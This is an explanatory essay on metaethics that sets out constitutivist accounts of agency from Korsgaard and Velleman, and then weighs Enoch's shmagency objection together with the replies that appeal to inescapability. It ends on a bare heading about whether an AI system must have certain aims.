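# Enoch's shmagency objection: can the nature of agency tell us what we ought to do?

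## What do constitutivists claim about action and reasons?

Constitutivism is the view that some reasons or norms get their authority from what it is to act, or to be an agent at all. An agent is anything that does things, as opposed to merely having things happen to it. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant. Its two most prominent recent defenders, Christine Korsgaard of Harvard and J. David Velleman of New York University, share the general strategy but start from quite different accounts of action. David Enoch raised the shmagency objection against this strategy in 2006.

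### Why the authority of morality is a puzzle

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. The fact that a bridge is out is a normative reason to brake, even for a driver who hasn't seen the sign. Such reasons, like "oughts" of every kind, are called normative because they concern what to do and not merely what is the case.

Some normative reasons depend on what a person wants. *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (Katsafanas 2018) gives the example of Allen, who has a reason to go to the cinema because he wants to see the film, and Betty, who has no such reason because she doesn't want to see it. But if Allen has a grudge against his uncle, stands to inherit from him, has no qualms about hurting people and is confident that nobody will catch him, then all his motives favour killing his uncle. Most people still want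 to say that he has a reason not to, and that reason can't come from his desires.

Philosophers have two standard responses. Internalists hold that a person's reasons always depend on desires or aims that the person has, or would have after deliberating properly. They can easily explain the cinema case, but they seem to have to say that Allen has no reason to act differently. Externalists can say that Allen has such a reason, because they hold that reasons need not depend on a person's desires or aims. But Bernard Williams asked how a reason that connects with none of a person's motives could ever get the person to act, and J. L. Mackie thought that objective values with a demand for action built into them would be unlike anything else in the universe. The puzzle also extends beyond morality. Someone who sets out to do something ought, it seems, to take the necessary steps, and one can ask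 why that "ought" is binding too.

### Houses, chess and belief

Constitutivists begin with standards whose authority nobody finds mysterious. A house needs a roof because it won't shelter anybody without one. If someone asks why a house should shelter anybody, Korsgaard's answer, as Silverstein (2016) explains in *Teleology and Normativity*, is that this is simply what houses are, and whoever asks has not understood what a house is. The questions stop there, without any appeal to the builder's tastes. A house that gives no shelter is defective as a house. A fluorescent purple house may be ugly, but that is a failing by an aesthetic standard, and it makes sense to ask why anyone should care about that standard.

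The shelter standard is a constitutive norm, a standard that applies to a thing or an activity because of its constitutive aim or nature. A constitutive aim is one that an activity must have in order to be that activity. Katsafanas sets two conditions: every instance of the activity has the aim, and having the aim is part of what makes it an instance. In his example, a chess player can put off checkmate to prolong the game, or try a risky line for fun, but someone who moves the pieces legally with no interest in checkmate isn't really playing.

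Belief resembles action more closely than houses or chess do. A person can daydream about slaying a dragon, and in that sense represent it as true that she is slaying one, without believing it. *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* (Clark 2014) sets out Velleman's account of the difference: to believe something is to represent it as true with the aim of getting the truth on that question, and the daydreamer lacks this aim. The aim is to believe a thing only if it is true, not to collect as many truths as possible. So a false belief fails as a belief, even if it makes the believer happy. It is still fully a belief, though, whereas we might doubt whether a house that shelters nobody is a house.

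Getting from aims to reasons takes another premise, which Katsafanas calls Success: if something aims at a goal, the goal is a standard of success for it and generates reasons. For example, a chess player has a reason to move the rook if the move brings checkmate closer. If action as such had a constitutive aim, everyone who acts, including Allen, would have reasons of this kind, no matter what else they wanted. Such an aim is hard to find because taking a nap, robbing a shop and writing a philosophy paper don't appear to have much in common.

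### Korsgaard: acting as making oneself one

Korsgaard looks for what actions have in common in how a movement relates to the person who moves. Waving is something a person does, whereas a twitch just happens in her arm. Korsgaard (2008) argues in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* that a movement is an action only if the whole person produces it. If a single impulse inside her produces it, or something outside her does, it isn't her action. She takes this model from Plato, who compared the soul to a city. A city acts only through its constitution, so a riot in one quarter is not an act of the city.

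The route from there to morality has several steps, which Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, and Katsafanas both reconstruct. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. For a movement to be my action, I must be its author, and I must be its author as a unified whole.
2. Self-conscious beings can stand back from their desires. I want to go for a walk and I also want to go on working, and I am aware of both. To decide, I need some principle of choice, such as "follow the strongest desire" or "do the honourable thing".
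3. Choosing on a principle is what makes the choice mine. Otherwise one desire has simply beaten another, and I was only the place where it happened.
4. The principle cannot apply to this one occasion alone. Korsgaard calls willing of that kind "particularistic" and thinks it impossible. If I back this desire now, with no implication for any other case, then nothing separates me from the desire, and there is no person over and above the string of impulses.
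5. So I must will my principle as a universal law. But that is Kant's categorical imperative: act only on principles that you can will as laws for everyone.

If this works, anyone who acts at all has already taken on the basic principle of Kantian morality. Korsgaard (2009) concludes in *Self-constitution* that the function of an action is to constitute the person who does it, and that only morally good action can serve that function.

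The move from step 4 to step 5 may seem very quick, and Korsgaard's later work helps a little. In *How We Can Be Free* (Korsgaard 2024), she compares the categorical imperative with the much less controversial hypothetical imperative, the principle that one must take the means to one's ends. Kant thought that only the categorical imperative needed a special defence, because a person's desire for the end supplies the motive for the means. Korsgaard thinks this is a mistake. Someone who only wants to be healthy isn't committed to exercising, but someone who wills it is, because to will an end is to set oneself to cause it. The hypothetical imperative therefore gets its authority from the nature of willing, and so, she argues, does the categorical one. Following the hypothetical imperative makes an action effective, and acting on a principle one has chosen for oneself makes the action's effects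 one's own. If she is right, someone who accepts means-end reasoning but demands a further defence of morality is applying a double standard.

The argument against particularistic willing challenges the sceptic without fully answering them. It rules out acting on no principle, but it is much less clear that it rules out acting consistently on a nasty one. Korsgaard herself says Kant still had to prove that the principles we ought to treat as laws are the ones we would treat as laws for anyone in our circumstances.

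Wrongdoing raises the same problem. If following the categorical imperative is part of what makes a movement an action, how does anyone ever do wrong? Korsgaard answers that unity comes in degrees. Just as a shabby house is still a house, a bad action is still an action, but it constitutes its agent badly. Pauer-Studer objects that people who pursue evil ends often reflect carefully on their plans and may be as unified as anyone. Silverstein points out that, on Korsgaard's view, the worse an action is, the less of an action it is, and so the less the standard for actions applies to it. Korsgaard accepts this consequence, but it is an odd one for a theory meant to give criticism of wrongdoers some authority.

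### Velleman: acting as making sense

*How We Get Along* (Velleman 2009) opens with an example of sobbing. At first you can't control the crying. After a while you collect yourself, and from then on you are having a good cry. The tears may be the same, so what has changed?

Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, answers that the first crying only expressed the grief. In the good cry, you are also aware of the grief, you see crying as the thing that makes sense to do, and you continue partly for that reason. If you had been unable to think of anything to cry about, you would have wondered why you were crying and the tears would have tapered off. On this view, a drive towards self-understanding turns behaviour into action by guiding it. This drive is a disposition to do what makes sense to oneself.

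Velleman claims that the drive to understand oneself is a second-order motive, one that concerns how a person acts on their other motives. He is not making the absurd claim that people do everything in order to understand themselves. Grief makes a person cry, for example, and the drive can only reinforce the crying or hold it back. Clark quotes his comparison with efficiency, which a person can pursue only in the course of pursuing something else. Someone who shops efficiently is still after the groceries. An action "makes sense" here if one can explain it, in everyday psychological terms, by the agent's motives, habits and traits, even if it is neither appropriate nor wise.

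Part of the case for such a drive is that it would explain why people normally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. In Katsafanas's example, if I want a cup of coffee, I understand what I am doing when I walk to the kitchen and pour one, but not when I pour the whole pot down the sink. Someone who dislikes being baffled by her own behaviour will tend to do what she expects herself to do, so her expectations about her own actions will tend to come true. Velleman also appeals to social psychology, particularly experiments in which people come to want what the experimenter has induced them to choose.

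Hazlett (2009), in a review of *How We Get Along*, objects that when he is hungry and eats a bagel, he is at no point trying to do something intelligible. Velleman's view that the process is mostly unconscious weakens this objection, since Hazlett wouldn't notice an unconscious drive while eating. But the experiments can only show that the drive is common in people. Whether something without it could act depends on what action is, and to answer that, Velleman has to rely on how well his theory explains the features of action in general.

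The normative part is modelled on belief. Just as truth is the standard for every belief, whatever it is about, intelligibility is the standard for every action, whatever else the agent is after. A reason for an action is a consideration indicating that the action would make sense. Clark doubts that this yields a standard shared by all agents. He points out that everyone who searches is trying to find something, but there needn't be one thing they are all trying to find. Similarly, I may aim only to make sense in cooking this dinner, and you may aim only to make sense in fixing that bicycle. Velleman replies that an aim tied to a single action couldn't help anyone choose between actions. Before I have decided whether to cook or go out, I am already looking for whichever makes more sense. His reply seems right, at least for actions that people deliberate about.

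Velleman's theory gives some support to morality, but indirectly. It is easier to make sense of oneself among people who find one intelligible, and easier still with shared routines and expectations that everybody can follow. As Hazlett reports the argument, this creates a rational pressure towards ways of life with "universality, transparency, and mutuality". Katsafanas, quoting both philosophers, notes that Korsgaard hopes to derive "Enlightenment morality" from the nature of agency, while Velleman derives only norms that "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it". On Korsgaard's theory, Allen cannot kill his uncle without violating a principle to which he commits himself by acting at all. On Velleman's, the murder might make excellent sense coming from a man like Allen. Hazlett similarly worries that a committed racist who can find no intelligible way to share a drinking fountain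 with the people she despises would seem to have a reason not to share it.

### Content and authority

Any constitutivist theory must account for both the content and the authority of norms. It must show that particular norms follow from the nature of action, and it must explain why those norms bind the people they apply to. Korsgaard draws the same distinction in her reading of Kant. On that reading, we can work out the content of a categorical imperative just by asking what law could hold unconditionally for all rational beings. Whether that law binds us is a further question, which an argument about its content won't answer.

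The more constitutivists build into their account of action, the more norms they can derive from it, but the easier the account is to dispute. Katsafanas illustrates this with driving. If we define driving as operating a vehicle while trying to obey the traffic laws, it follows that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights. But this follows only because the definition includes trying to obey the law, and the definition is a bad one, since plenty of people drive without trying to do so. It would be more impressive to start from something nobody disputes, such as that action is movement towards a goal, and derive a reason to help others. The most cautious constitutivists claim to derive only the means-end principle. Korsgaard is among the most ambitious, Velleman is somewhere in the middle, and Michael Smith takes a different route, through the desires that a fully rational agent would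 have.

Constitutivism attracts people because of its explanation of authority, and it appeals especially to those who dislike both internalism and externalism. Constitutivists agree with internalists that Allen's reason depends on something in Allen, which explains how it could move him without appealing to Mackie's strange values. But that something is an aim or principle that every agent has, so the reason is as universal as externalists want. Clark explains that Velleman makes this point with a distinction from Williams. A demand can be objective because it is part of the fabric of the world, or because it is part of the point of view from which anyone decides what to do. Hazlett wonders whether this is progress, and asks why normativity would be less puzzling as a feature of agency if it was puzzling as a feature of the world.

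The constitutivist's best reply is probably to return to the example of the house, where the builder's "why" questions ended without anyone having to discover a strange new fact about houses. A builder can give up building houses, but Korsgaard thinks that human beings cannot give up the work of constituting themselves. This is why, as Pauer-Studer notes, she calls the standards of agency "unconditionally binding".

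## Why does Enoch ask for a reason to be an agent?

A builder who knows that houses need roofs can still ask whether to build a house. If nobody needs the house, she has no reason to put up its roof. David Enoch thinks agency leaves the same kind of question open. Even if anyone who acts is committed to unifying herself, as Korsgaard holds, or to making sense of herself, as Velleman holds, we can still ask what reason she has to be an agent. Enoch argues that constitutivists need an answer and can't get one from their own theory.

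### Chess in a collapsing building

Enoch compares agency to a game. In chess, the aim of checkmate determines which move is correct. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) illustrates Enoch's point with a chess player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may still be the correct move, but the player ought to get up and leave. She ought to make the correct move only if she has some reason to be playing chess.

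Other considerations can also give a player reasons to play badly. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, imagines someone who has made a bet and will probably lose his home unless he loses the game. He still needs to know which moves are good, but only to avoid them.

A constitutivist might reply that the player in the collapsing building does have a reason to advance the rook, but that her reason to stay alive outweighs it. We would expect this from Katsafanas's premise that aims generate reasons. The reply is harder to apply to another of Paakkunainen's examples. Suppose I make up a game of stealing food from children, with rules and a way of winning, and then find that I can't stop playing. Snatching a sandwich may be an excellent move in this game, but I don't seem to have even a weak reason to snatch it. Katsafanas could insist that I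 do. Paakkunainen allows that this reply is possible, but points out that it has a serious drawback. If every aim generates reasons, then plenty of reasons will have nothing to do with the special aim of agency, and constitutivism becomes just one version of the theory that reasons come from aims.

### The argument

Enoch's 2006 argument carries this thought over to agency. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

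1. Grant the constitutivist's theory of action. Perhaps every action does aim at self-constitution, or at self-understanding.
2. Grant also that a norm follows from this aim, so that some actions are better than others as actions.
3. This norm applies only to agents, just as the norms of chess apply only to chess players.
4. A norm of this kind gives people reasons only if they have a reason to take part in the activity. So the theory yields only a conditional: if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to do X.
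5. To conclude that you have a reason to do X, we must add that you do have a reason to be an agent. This is itself a normative claim.
6. The norms of agency can't establish that claim, because they give you reasons only if you already have a reason to be an agent.
7. So if anyone has a reason to do anything, at least one reason has some other source. Constitutivism therefore can't be "the whole story of normativity", in the words that Silverstein quotes from Enoch.

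Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that morality could be derived from the nature of action, which other critics deny. A better theory of action would therefore not help his opponents. His conclusion also allows that facts about agency could settle much of what we ought to do, if we have a reason to be agents that comes from a source other than agency. But constitutivists would then have to give up the claim to have explained where the authority of norms ultimately comes from, and that explanation was the main attraction of their view.

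Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, credits Elijah Millgram with pointing out in 2005, before Enoch, that constitutivism might be open to this kind of criticism. Millgram didn't go as far as Enoch, who thinks the criticism defeats the whole strategy.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, and the evidence for that step comes from what we think about games and similar practices. Flowerree's *Epistemic Schmagency?* adds examples from etiquette. According to one old guide, anyone who receives a gift should post a note of thanks, preferably within a week. A person can know this rule and still ask whether the practice is worth joining.

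### The shmagent

Enoch presents the objection through an imaginary character, the shmagent, who tells Korsgaard, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." If agents have to aim at constituting themselves, then perhaps he isn't an agent, but he doesn't see why he should be one. He is quite content to be a shmagent and perform shmactions.

By stipulation, a shmagent is not an agent, because he lacks the aim that is constitutive of agency. He is otherwise very similar to agents, and his shmactions are very similar to actions. Enoch's objection doesn't depend on Korsgaard's theory. Against Velleman, the shmagent would say that he has no interest in understanding himself. Ferrero points out that, for any standard a constitutivist proposes, one can imagine a shmagent who is indifferent to it.

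The opening line of the speech is about labels. Someone who moves chess pieces with no interest in checkmate can happily agree that he isn't really playing chess. As Flowerree describes the shmagent's attitude, the only penalty for ignoring the rules is not deserving to be called a chess player or an agent. Someone who doesn't care what he is called has no reason to mind.

Ferrero explains that the shmagent needn't be a sceptic who thinks that nobody has a reason to do anything. The shmagent could believe that Allen, the man with the rich uncle, has a conclusive reason not to commit murder, as does everyone else, and deny only that this reason ultimately comes from what it is to be an agent. It might come simply from the fact that the uncle would die. Enoch himself is a realist, who thinks that there are facts about reasons which don't depend on the nature of agency. A sceptic can give the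 same speech as the shmagent, but has to add that there is no reason to be an agent.

The stipulations may not fit together. Both Ferrero and Silverstein doubt that anything could lack what makes agents agents and still be very similar to them. Silverstein compares the idea to a game that is just like chess except that it has no board, no pieces and different rules. On Korsgaard's theory, a person with no principle of choice would be much more like an animal that follows its strongest urge than like a philosopher making a speech. If we find it easy to picture a shmagent who plans holidays and argues about ethics, we are probably doubting Korsgaard's theory of action, which Enoch promised to grant.

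This criticism of the character seems right. The ease with which we imagine shmagents is weak evidence against the constitutivist strategy, since it may only show that a particular theory of action is wrong. But the numbered argument doesn't mention shmagents. If norms like those of chess give reasons only to people who have a reason to take part, and agency is no exception, then constitutivists have a problem even if shmagents are impossible.

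### Does the argument prove too much?

If agency is optional, shmagency presumably is too, and anyone who weighs one against the other must do so from a standpoint that belongs to neither. Ferrero calls the wider enterprise they are engaged in "uberagency". A constitutivist might then look for the source of reasons in the nature of uberagency. But we can imagine a shm-uberagent, who is indifferent to the standards of uberagency and would need a reason to adopt them. The same problem arises at every further level, so if Enoch's question refutes constitutivism about agency, it refutes constitutivism about any enterprise.

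Ferrero presents the regress as showing how far the objection reaches, not as a flaw in it. His own reply is that agency is inescapable in a way that chess is not. Still, an argument is suspicious if it defeats every version of a theory before anyone has looked at the details, because it may have assumed at the start that the theory is false. The objection also seems to apply beyond constitutivism. If a realist says there are independent facts about what we have reason to do, someone can ask why we should care about those facts.

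Enoch has a decent answer to the question about realism. Someone who asks for a reason to do what she has a reason to do is asking for something she already has. But it doesn't seem confused in this way to ask for a reason to do what would be good as an exercise of agency, because "good as an exercise of agency" is a different description from "what I have reason to do", just as "good as a chess move" is. At each level of the regress we get another description of what some enterprise requires, so the question can arise again.

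Enoch can also deny that he needs uberagency. The regress begins only if we assume that anyone who asks about reasons must be taking part in some enterprise whose standards settle the answer. For a realist, asking whether to be an agent is asking what counts in favour of being one, and the answer doesn't have to come from a larger enterprise.

This defence relies on a view of reasons that constitutivists reject. They can say that the two descriptions pick out the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do, even if it takes philosophical work to find that out. Flowerree therefore thinks that the objection persuades realists but not their opponents, and that constitutivists who dismiss it as question-begging only reach an impasse. The regress doesn't resolve that impasse, but it shows that Enoch objects to the whole idea that standards get their authority from what is constitutive of an activity,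 and that agency is only the most promising case for it.

### Could agents have reasons without a reason to be agents?

Paakkunainen disputes step 4 directly. She thinks constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent, so it doesn't matter whether they can find one.

Paakkunainen starts by supposing that there is a reason to be an agent. If it comes from something other than agency, then constitutivism is incomplete, just as Enoch says. If it comes from agency, constitutivists have to explain how, but they already had to do that for every other reason. So having a reason to be an agent wouldn't help constitutivists, and Paakkunainen infers that it is hard to see how lacking one could hurt them.

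That inference is too quick, because Enoch thinks a reason to be an agent would give the norms of agency their authority. Constitutivists would have to give up their larger ambitions to rely on such a reason, but without it those norms would give nobody any reasons. To answer Enoch, Paakkunainen needs to show that reasons can arise from something that isn't itself backed by a reason.

She argues for this by analogy with colours and shapes. Objects may be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, perhaps together with some facts about the people who look at them. Those facts are not themselves red, and no other red object is needed to make these ones red. Similarly, a ball is spherical because of how its particles are arranged, whether or not the particles are spherical. So things can have a property because of facts that don't involve anything else with that property. If reasons work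 in the same way, the nature of agency could give Allen a reason to spare his uncle even if there is no further reason for him to be an agent.

Flowerree makes a similar point about ordinary practices. A driver who can't think of any reason why she is driving should still keep to the correct side of the road, and someone who takes up croquet on a whim still has reason to follow the rules. The driving example isn't very convincing, because the oncoming traffic gives her a reason to keep to her side regardless of what is constitutive of driving. Croquet is a better case, but Enoch can say that the whim provides the reason, or that the player has no reason to follow the rules once the whim has passed.

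Paakkunainen suggests that Enoch asks for a reason to be an agent partly because of the opponents he chose. In her earlier work, Korsgaard held that something is a reason only if it survives clear-headed, well-informed and sceptical reflection. If a clear-headed person can still ask "Why be an agent?", that view may be in trouble. But other constitutivists needn't promise to satisfy every well-informed sceptic, since we don't ask that of most philosophical theories. So Paakkunainen's reply defends constitutivism in general better than it defends Korsgaard's version.

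Enoch could respond that reasons are unlike redness. Many realists, including Enoch, think that normative facts are too different from other facts to rest on them alone. Paakkunainen answers that critics who believe this should argue for it directly, and that asking for a reason to be an agent then adds nothing. This seems fair. Silverstein reports that Enoch comes close to agreeing in his 2011 paper, where he uses the objection to illustrate doubts about whether what is constitutive of agency has any normative standing.

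Enoch's chess example is a better response, and it doesn't depend on any general claim about normative facts. The constitutive standards of chess determine which moves are good chess moves, but they don't give anyone a reason to make them. So a standard can be constitutive of an activity without providing reasons, and constitutivists have to explain what agency has that chess lacks. Paakkunainen agrees, though she thinks they had to explain this even before Enoch raised his objection.

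She also sketches how constitutivists might meet this burden. Normative reasons are plausibly the considerations that a person takes into account when she deliberates well. If deliberating well were the same as deliberating in a way that is good by the standards of agency, those standards would determine what our reasons are. But it is difficult to establish that the two are the same. A jewel thief can deliberate superbly as a jewel thief, weighing up the alarms and the guards, without responding to the reasons she actually has. Constitutivists must show that deliberating well as an agent, unlike deliberating well as a jewel thief, does mean responding well to reasons.

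Paakkunainen suggests checking whether a theory of agency, defended on independent grounds, matches our firmest intuitions about which reasons we have. A close match would probably not be an accident. But Enoch could explain it by saying that agents are good as agents when they respond to reasons that don't depend on the nature of agency. To rule out that explanation, constitutivists need an account of agency that doesn't already mention reasons. Velleman's theory offers one, but it matches our intuitions poorly, since it may imply that Allen has an excellent reason to kill his uncle.

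## Does it matter that we cannot question agency from outside it?

A chess player can quit the game if her building is about to collapse, and the aim of checkmate then no longer applies to her. Many constitutivists think agency is different because nobody can quit it, or at least nobody can quit it and still ask what she has reason to do. If they are right, the standards of agency might have an authority that the standards of chess lack.

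### Our plight

Korsgaard puts the idea most starkly when, in words that Silverstein quotes, she calls agency "our plight" and says that we are "condemned to choice and action". Someone who decides to stay in bed and do nothing has still made a decision, and staying in bed is something she does. Korsgaard is describing the human condition here, not replying to Enoch. In *Shmagency Revisited*, his chapter in Brady's collection *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011), Enoch says he knows of no attempt to defend her kind of constitutivism against his objection. But a Korsgaardian could easily reply that when the shmagent says he would rather not act, saying so is an action, and so is whatever he chooses to do next.

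Taken literally, the claim that we can't escape agency is false. Silverstein points out that people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep, usually without choosing to. Nobody can intentionally leave agency except by acting, but Silverstein also can't leave his office without first doing something in it, such as standing up. He can still leave the office, and he can sensibly ask whether to stay there.

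Showing that agency really is inescapable might not help Korsgaard either. Silverstein suggests that questions about what people ought to do seem out of place where they have no alternatives. In his example, if I am falling from a great height and can't stop, it is pointless to ask whether I should be falling. So if we can't avoid being agents, agency might have no more authority over us than gravity does.

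### Who is asking?

Velleman and Ferrero both accept that people stop exercising agency when they sleep or die, but they argue that anyone who questions or assesses agency is already exercising it. Enoch and Ferrero both call this dialectical inescapability. Suppose someone asks why she should aim to make sense of herself. She is asking for a reason, and on Velleman's theory only beings who already have that aim look for reasons. Without it, he says, "you cannot demand reasons for acting or aiming".

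Velleman also asks who is posing the question "Why be an agent?" It could be an agent, making an autonomous choice between agency and shmagency, or a shmagent, making what Velleman calls an "autonomish shmoice". The question is internal if someone who is already an agent asks it, and external if it comes from a standpoint outside agency.

Velleman thinks the internal question has an answer, because agents aim to make sense to themselves, and it makes sense to try to make sense. A shmagent who uttered the same words would be asking for something else, perhaps shmeasons for shmactions. And if someone utters them from no standpoint at all, Velleman thinks they have not yet asked a question. Enoch explains this with the sentence "How can I play well?", which has no answer until we know which game the speaker means.

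Ferrero distinguishes agency from chess in two ways. First, agency has the largest jurisdiction. Anyone who plays chess is exercising agency, and so is anyone who gets up from the board, although getting up isn't a move in chess. Even a person who suspended all her projects to work out which were worth resuming would still be acting. Second, agency is closed under reflection. I can put a game of chess on hold while I consider whether to finish it, but I can't do the same with agency, because weighing reasons for being an agent is itself an exercise of agency.

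Ferrero argues that suicide is not a counterexample, because a person who contemplates it follows the standards of agency right up to the end. She asks whether she has a good enough reason to end her agency, and if she decides that she has, she must still choose and carry out the means. A being completely indifferent to those standards could exist, but it couldn't argue with anyone. If it happened to produce the shmagent's speech, Ferrero thinks we would have no more need to answer it than to answer a parrot that had learned the words.

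By his own account, this disarms the shmagent without refuting him. It also leaves the internal question open, and an agent who asks that question has to use the standards of agency to answer it. Ferrero denies that this is viciously circular. The rules of chess settle which moves are legal whether or not anyone has a reason to play. Likewise, the standards of agency settle what counts as a good answer to a practical question, even if the answer is that one shouldn't be an agent. An agent who discovered this ought to stop responding to reasons immediately, but if she stopped because of her discovery, she would be responding to a reason.

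### Playing under protest

Enoch anticipated the appeal to inescapability in 2006. He argued that even if the shmagent can't opt out of the game of agency, he can "play it half-heartedly, indeed under protest", without accepting its aims as his own.

Ferrero replies that we understand how someone can play chess half-heartedly only because that player is wholeheartedly doing something else. If a gunman makes me go through the motions of a game, I am not really trying to win, but I am trying to stay alive, and my pretence is a fully intentional action. So nobody could merely pretend to be an agent, because only an agent can pretend. Ferrero also considers people who struggle to do what they think they should. Their struggles show that being an agent is hard, but not that it is optional.

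Enoch's later example is harder to treat as a pretence. He describes himself as a grudging patriot. He thinks patriotism is morally unjustified, but the national anthem moves him, and he cares how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. He has tried to stop caring and can't. If he asks why he should care about the tennis, the reply "But you do care!" would be true but wouldn't answer his question.

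Returning to the dispute in 2018, Ferrero conceded that a motive doesn't gain authority by being impossible to resist. An addict who hates her addiction has no better reason to take the drug just because she can't help taking it. But Ferrero denies that anyone could be alienated from her whole agency as Enoch is from his patriotism. To disown a motive, a person has to stand back from it and refuse to identify with it, and in doing so she exercises her agency. Someone who only watched her own behaviour, with no power to accept or reject any of it, wouldn't be in a position to protest. This seems right, but it leaves very little that a person can't disown. The ability to stand back from one's motives falls far short of a commitment to Kant's universal law, or even to Velleman's aim of self-understanding.

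Enoch generalizes from the patriot. We can't infer "you should do X" from "you actually do X", and he thinks inferring it from "you inescapably do X" is no better. Velleman suggests that inescapability makes the question moot, which is different from answering it. Enoch grants that it would be unwise to spend much effort deciding whether to do something we can't avoid. But he and Velleman are trying to explain where reasons get their authority, and a question of no practical use can still expose a gap in the explanation.

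Enoch also doubts that agents must care about the aims constitutivists assign to them. When he plays chess with his daughter, he keeps to the rules but doesn't care who wins, and he may even let her win. By Ferrero's standards he isn't really playing, though most people would say he is.

Enoch is right that constitutivists can't infer that we ought to pursue an aim from the fact that we can't help having it. But Velleman and Ferrero can use inescapability to argue instead that nobody is in a position to ask the external question, so constitutivists don't need to answer it.

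### The critic who wrote a paper

Enoch thinks this argument misunderstands the sceptic's role. He imagines a philosopher who believes that writing papers makes her colleagues superficial, and that only books bring progress. She argues this in a paper and sends it to a journal. Her colleagues can point out that she is doing what she condemns, which may embarrass her. But if her arguments are sound, they still shouldn't be writing papers. Enoch calls it "the mistake of the adversarial stance" to think that finding fault with the person who raises a problem solves it. An objection can be devastating, he says, "even coming from the mouth of a parrot". The sceptic only represents a difficulty in our own commitments, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could actually be a shmagent.

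Ferrero answered in 2018 that the two cases differ. The critic of papers has an argument that people who write papers can assess for themselves. Enoch asks a question and claims that constitutivists can't answer it using only what is constitutive of agency, but he has no comparable argument that agency is unjustified. Being unable to answer the question that way is a problem for constitutivists only if it can be asked from outside agency, so it is relevant to show that it can't be.

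Ferrero claims no more than this, and he rejects most other appeals to inescapability. We can suspend our agency by taking a sleeping pill, even though we can't do it just by deciding to. And although we have to work constantly to hold ourselves together as agents, that only makes it more pressing to ask whether the work is worthwhile. He thinks only dialectical inescapability helps constitutivists, and it blocks the external question. Agents can still ask the internal question, but they can answer it only by the standards of agency, so Ferrero doesn't think that asking it challenges those standards. He wants critics to show that the standards are inconsistent, and he thinks Enoch hasn't tried.

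The distinction between having an argument and having a question is a good one, and the paper's example doesn't address it. But Enoch can deny that the question has to be asked from a particular standpoint. As a realist, he takes "Why should I care about understanding myself?" to be a complete question about what counts in favour of caring. By contrast, "The Empire State Building is taller" is incomplete, because it leaves out what the building is taller than. Enoch's question doesn't seem to leave anything out, and he thinks that if a question seems to make sense, that is strong evidence that it does.

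Enoch accepts that a sufficiently powerful theory could outweigh this evidence. Perhaps Velleman's theory explains so much about action that we should believe it even though it implies that an apparently good question is defective. Enoch replies that a realist could accept all of Velleman's explanations and add just one independent reason to care about self-understanding. The external question would then make sense, and the theory would still explain everything that Velleman's does.

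This leaves one reason that the nature of agency doesn't explain. Enoch doesn't think this is much of a disadvantage, but it is a very large one for someone who became a constitutivist to avoid Mackie's strange objective values.

### Good reasons to stop being an agent

Silverstein defends constitutivism without relying on inescapability. He says people ask the internal question all the time, such as when they wonder whether to take a nap, whether to have a general anaesthetic or a local one, or whether to throw themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. Sometimes the answer is that one ought to suspend one's agency, or even end it. This might look awkward for constitutivists, because if the aim of agency is the source of our reasons, it is hard to see how we could have reasons to give agency up.

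Silverstein answers with a deliberately simple theory, on which every action aims at the agent's own pleasure and the correct action is therefore the one that brings her the most pleasure. As Henry Sidgwick observed, people who pursue pleasure too keenly tend to miss it, so an agent would sometimes enjoy herself more if she stopped deliberating altogether. By the pleasure standard, she then ought to suspend her agency. But she ought to do this only because the standard applies to her, so she can't use the recommendation as evidence that the standard has no authority. Similarly, someone who obeys a court order to leave the country doesn't undermine the court's authority. The standard doesn't apply to her while her agency is suspended, but it applies again as soon as she considers what to do next.

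Silverstein thinks the authority of the standards never depended on whether agency was worth having, so Ferrero needn't have worried about whether agency can justify itself. Paakkunainen also holds that constitutivism doesn't depend on our having a reason to be agents, but Silverstein goes further and tries to show that the external question makes no sense.

Silverstein takes the external question to be whether a being that isn't an agent could have a reason to become one. He returns to agency every morning when he wakes up, but he doesn't wake up for a reason, and he thinks it would be ludicrous to insist that he has one. A being that can't do anything for a reason has no use for reasons. Enoch could say that shmagents have reasons for shmactions, but we could just as well say that rocks perform "ractions", and we wouldn't conclude that rocks have reasons for raction. When "Why should I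 be an agent?" sounds like a sensible question, Silverstein thinks we are hearing the internal version, which the standards of agency can answer.

### Reasons and reasoning

Silverstein's defence rests on the premise that only beings who can reason about what to do have reasons to do anything. Squirrels do things, but they don't act for reasons, so Silverstein concludes that they don't have any. He notes that Enoch sometimes seems to disagree. Ordinary speech doesn't settle the matter. If a house is on fire and someone is asleep upstairs, we might naturally say there is every reason for her to wake up, even though she can't wake up for that reason. Silverstein could say this only means that it would be good for her to wake up, which would be equally true of a squirrel in a burning tree. *New Shmagency Worries*, a 2019 paper, accepts that agents who try to become shmagents defeat themselves,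 but objects that this overlooks shmagents who are already outside agency when they consider whether to be agents. If such beings are possible and can really consider anything, it is much harder to deny that they have reasons.

Even if only beings who can reason have reasons, it doesn't follow that the aim of agency determines which reasons they have. Only people who can read can follow a written recipe, but their ability to read doesn't make the recipe good. Enoch could accept that only agents have reasons and still say that Allen's reason to spare his uncle comes from what murder would do to the uncle.

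To rule this out, Silverstein needs a stronger claim. He says that being a reason for action just is being suitably related to the aim of action. Enoch had mentioned this possibility at the end of his 2011 chapter, but said he knew of no constitutivist who had developed it. He compares it to the view that having a duty to do something just is being under God's command to do it. On that view, we need no separate duty to obey God. Similarly, if Silverstein is right about what reasons are, constitutivists don't need a separate reason to care about the aim of agency.

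Enoch isn't sure that this is plausible, though he doesn't claim to know that it can't work. It is also unclear whether this explains the authority of reasons or assumes it. People accept that water is H2O because this explains much of how water behaves. Silverstein gives no comparable evidence for his claim about reasons, and he allows that the constitutivist story may have gaps. Without such evidence, a believer can claim with equal justification that reasons just are God's commands, and a hedonist can claim that they just are prospects of pleasure. Constitutivists can at least explain how reasons move people, since everyone who acts already has the aim that their reasons relate to. A realist will reply that this explains why a consideration moves someone, but not why it ought to.

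## Must a capable being, including an AI system, have certain aims?

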